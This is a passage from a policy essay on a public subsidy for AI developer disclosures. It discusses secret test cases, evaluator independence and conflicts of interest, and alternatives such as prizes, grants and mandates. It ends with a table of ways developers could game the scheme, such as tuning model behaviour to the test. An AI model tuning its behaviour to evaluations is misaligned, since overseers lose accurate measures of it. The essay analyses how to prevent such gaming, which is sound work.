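In this scheme, the agency uses new cases for every test, and its authority to pay lapses after three years unless an outside review finds that the test still tracks results in ordinary use. AI developers will probably ask for delays, as carmakers did over plug-in hybrids, but if payments stop unless the test passes review, developers that want the money have a reason to help fix it. The drawback is that a developer may not start a five-year research project for a subsidy that could end in three.

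### How much of the measure to keep secret

The agency keeps the cases secret until after the test and publishes nearly everything else. Esposito and Zhang recommend this because outsiders can spot a bad test if they know who writes the cases, how the agency checks for leaks and when it retires old cases, and none of this helps anyone cheat.

Some evaluators already work this way. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, keeps a set of tasks that it shares with no one. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, the shared tasks may have leaked. SecureBio also puts marker text in its tests to trace leaks, and reports only summary scores so that developers can't tell which tasks to practise. NIST has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation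 Program*.

Secret tests can mislead in another way. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 tests. Language models played the developers' strategy teams, the regulator and the investors. The study compared each test score with how well the tested model served the customers whose needs most resembled the test. Making all the tests secret narrowed the gap between the two on 10 tests but widened it on the other three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

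The gap widened because the hidden questions tested a slightly different mix of skills from the public ones. For example, a model might score 80 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge. A public medical test weighted 65 percent knowledge and 35 percent reasoning would give it 60.5. A hidden version that weights the two equally would give it 65, although the model is no better at medicine. When Dave and colleagues gave the hidden questions the same mix as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

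The simulation doesn't show how well secrecy prevents cheating. In the version that used simple rules instead of language models, over 90 percent of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and no developer was instructed to target the hidden questions. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. Its practical lesson is that an independent party should confirm that the hidden cases test what the agency has announced.

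An agency can also use secrecy to hide its own mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that institutions often cite gaming to avoid scrutiny of the algorithms they use to judge people. They say disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if the measure is an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, people can change the disclosed feature to their advantage, the change is worth the effort and expense, and it raises the score without improving what the score is meant to capture.

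Live test cases meet all four conditions, because a developer that knows the cases can prepare an explanation for each. The payment formula for the prediction task doesn't, because a developer can benefit from knowing it only by helping evaluators predict failures. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that institutions can safely publish error rates, so the agency should publish how often its test ranks developers wrongly in trials with known answers, and whether the mistakes favour large companies.

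Their argument applies equally to developers that cite trade secrets. They would let officials challenge such claims and vary disclosure by audience, so the public might get error rates while regulators see the code. In this scheme, evaluators can use confidential material in the task, but the developer earns the full rate only for material it also publishes.

In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, Talbert advises against disclosing an algorithm's criteria to the people it judges when they have a strong incentive to game them, the technical skill to do it, and a way to satisfy the measure without achieving the goal. AI developers would probably meet all three conditions. But the funder of a subsidy can hardly keep its criteria entirely secret, because developers can't work towards a goal they don't know.

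His other suggestion is easier to adopt. The U.S. Census Bureau lets qualified researchers work with sensitive data in secure centres without releasing the data to the public. A similar centre could hold past test cases and developers' confidential material, so researchers could test the agency's measure as well as the models. It would need secure facilities and staff. It would do little good if the agency admitted only friendly researchers.

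### Whether there are enough independent evaluators

Everything described so far depends on people who can examine an advanced AI model and are independent of its developer. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

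That may be enough for a small scheme. If it covers ten developers with two major releases a year, and auditing each release takes ten people three months, the audits need 50 full-time people and back-checks on a fifth of the work need 10 more. But evaluators specialize, with SecureBio working on biological risks and Apollo mainly on deception by models, so a lottery for a particular job might have only two or three qualified entrants.

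Demand for outside evaluation has also grown. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or their findings have little influence.

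Independence may be scarcer than skill. The main standard is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. As SecureBio, which helped write it, describes its own compliance, an evaluator

- gets enough access to the model, or says publicly that it didn't;
- takes no payment that depends on the result;
- lets no developer control its organization or finances;
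- discloses other conflicts of interest;
- chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions;
- lets developers request redactions of confidential business information but not of unfavourable results.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the checklist covers only whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses a job that ended last month or an offer for next month. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the correct checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, although the checklist didn't require it to. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

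The rule on financial control covers only the developer under evaluation, not its competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an interpretability company, would be one of its outside assessors. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

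Donations can create ties too. Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum, received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The employees made unrestricted donations from their personal holdings, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, and it keeps staff with a significant financial interest in a developer away from evaluations of that developer's systems.

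This is unusually candid, and nothing in it shows that donors influenced a finding. But a report that angered Anthropic's employees could put almost a third of Transluce's income at risk, and a harsh report on a competitor could please them. An agency that wanted an evaluator with no stake in the result couldn't easily assign Transluce to evaluate any leading developer.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that most of the Forum's twelve members have such ties, with staff and donors who often come from AI companies or from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. He asks whether anyone would trust similarly funded evaluators of oil companies. His case rests on relationships and how they look to the public, not on biased results, and METR's sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that evaluators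 with industry ties can still be critical. But appearances matter more for a subsidy than for private research because a subsidy spends public money.

A strict ban on recent employees would exclude many of the people who know these systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring them as subcontractors for narrow technical jobs and requiring that the lead auditor hold no shares in the company. The scheme could adopt that rule, add a four-year disclosure period and treat money from competitors the same as money from the developer. Public funding would help most, because evaluators could then turn down donations from people whose wealth depends on the results. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also calls for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after an unflattering report.

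### Prizes, grants and mandates

Instead of subsidizing developers, a government could offer a one-time prize for a result specified in advance, such as a method that finds a planted fault in a large model. The government pays nothing if nobody succeeds, and developers have little time to learn the test's weaknesses. But a prize suits a single breakthrough better than annual disclosure, and a university team may be unable to afford two years of work that might earn nothing.

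Research grants pay people who have no product to defend. The $4.8 million that one developer earned in the example would employ 16 researchers for a year at $300,000 each. Esposito and Zhang argue for public money on the grounds that private test makers capture only part of a good test's value and so invest too little in it. Grant recipients can also relabel their work, and they may prefer publishable questions to useful ones. The main limitation of grants is access, because they don't oblige developers to disclose anything.

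A mandate reaches developers that would never volunteer, and if one responds with an empty document, the public hasn't paid for it. However, a mandate needs a measure just as a subsidy does, and it needs enforcement, as the missing training data summaries in Europe showed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A law can require a company to disclose what it knows, but it can't require the company to discover how its model works.

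These limits suggest using the subsidy alongside mandates and grants. Mandates suit facts that developers already have, such as incidents and data sources, and can also guarantee access for outsiders. Grants suit independent research and writing new tests. The subsidy can then be fairly narrow, paying for explanations that only the developer can produce and that it wouldn't otherwise have produced.

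### Which gaming each choice limits

| Design choice | Gaming it limits | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for outsiders' success at a task | Relabelling; padded documents | Developers explain only the failures the task covers |
| Steady rate with a cap | Bunching at a pass mark | Luck earns money; developers bunch at the cap |
| Control group as the baseline | Inflated or depressed starting values | Developers publish less to widen the gap |
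| Legal duties that stay in force | Effort moved away from unpaid duties | Surface compliance with those duties |
| Auditor chosen by lottery and paid from a central fund | False reporting by friendly auditors | Too few qualified auditors; pressure from the agency |
| Back-checks by a second team | False reporting by auditors | Both teams use the same bad test |
| Second payment after a year of ordinary use | Behaviour tuned to the test | Developers hold most of the failure records |
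| Clawback with a moderate penalty | Relabelling; false reporting | Auditors can't recognize empty work or condemn real work |
| Scheduled expiry and review | Behaviour tuned to the test over several years | Developers lobby for delay; new questions cost more |
| Secret cases with published rules | Behaviour tuned to the test | Hidden cases test a different mix of skills |
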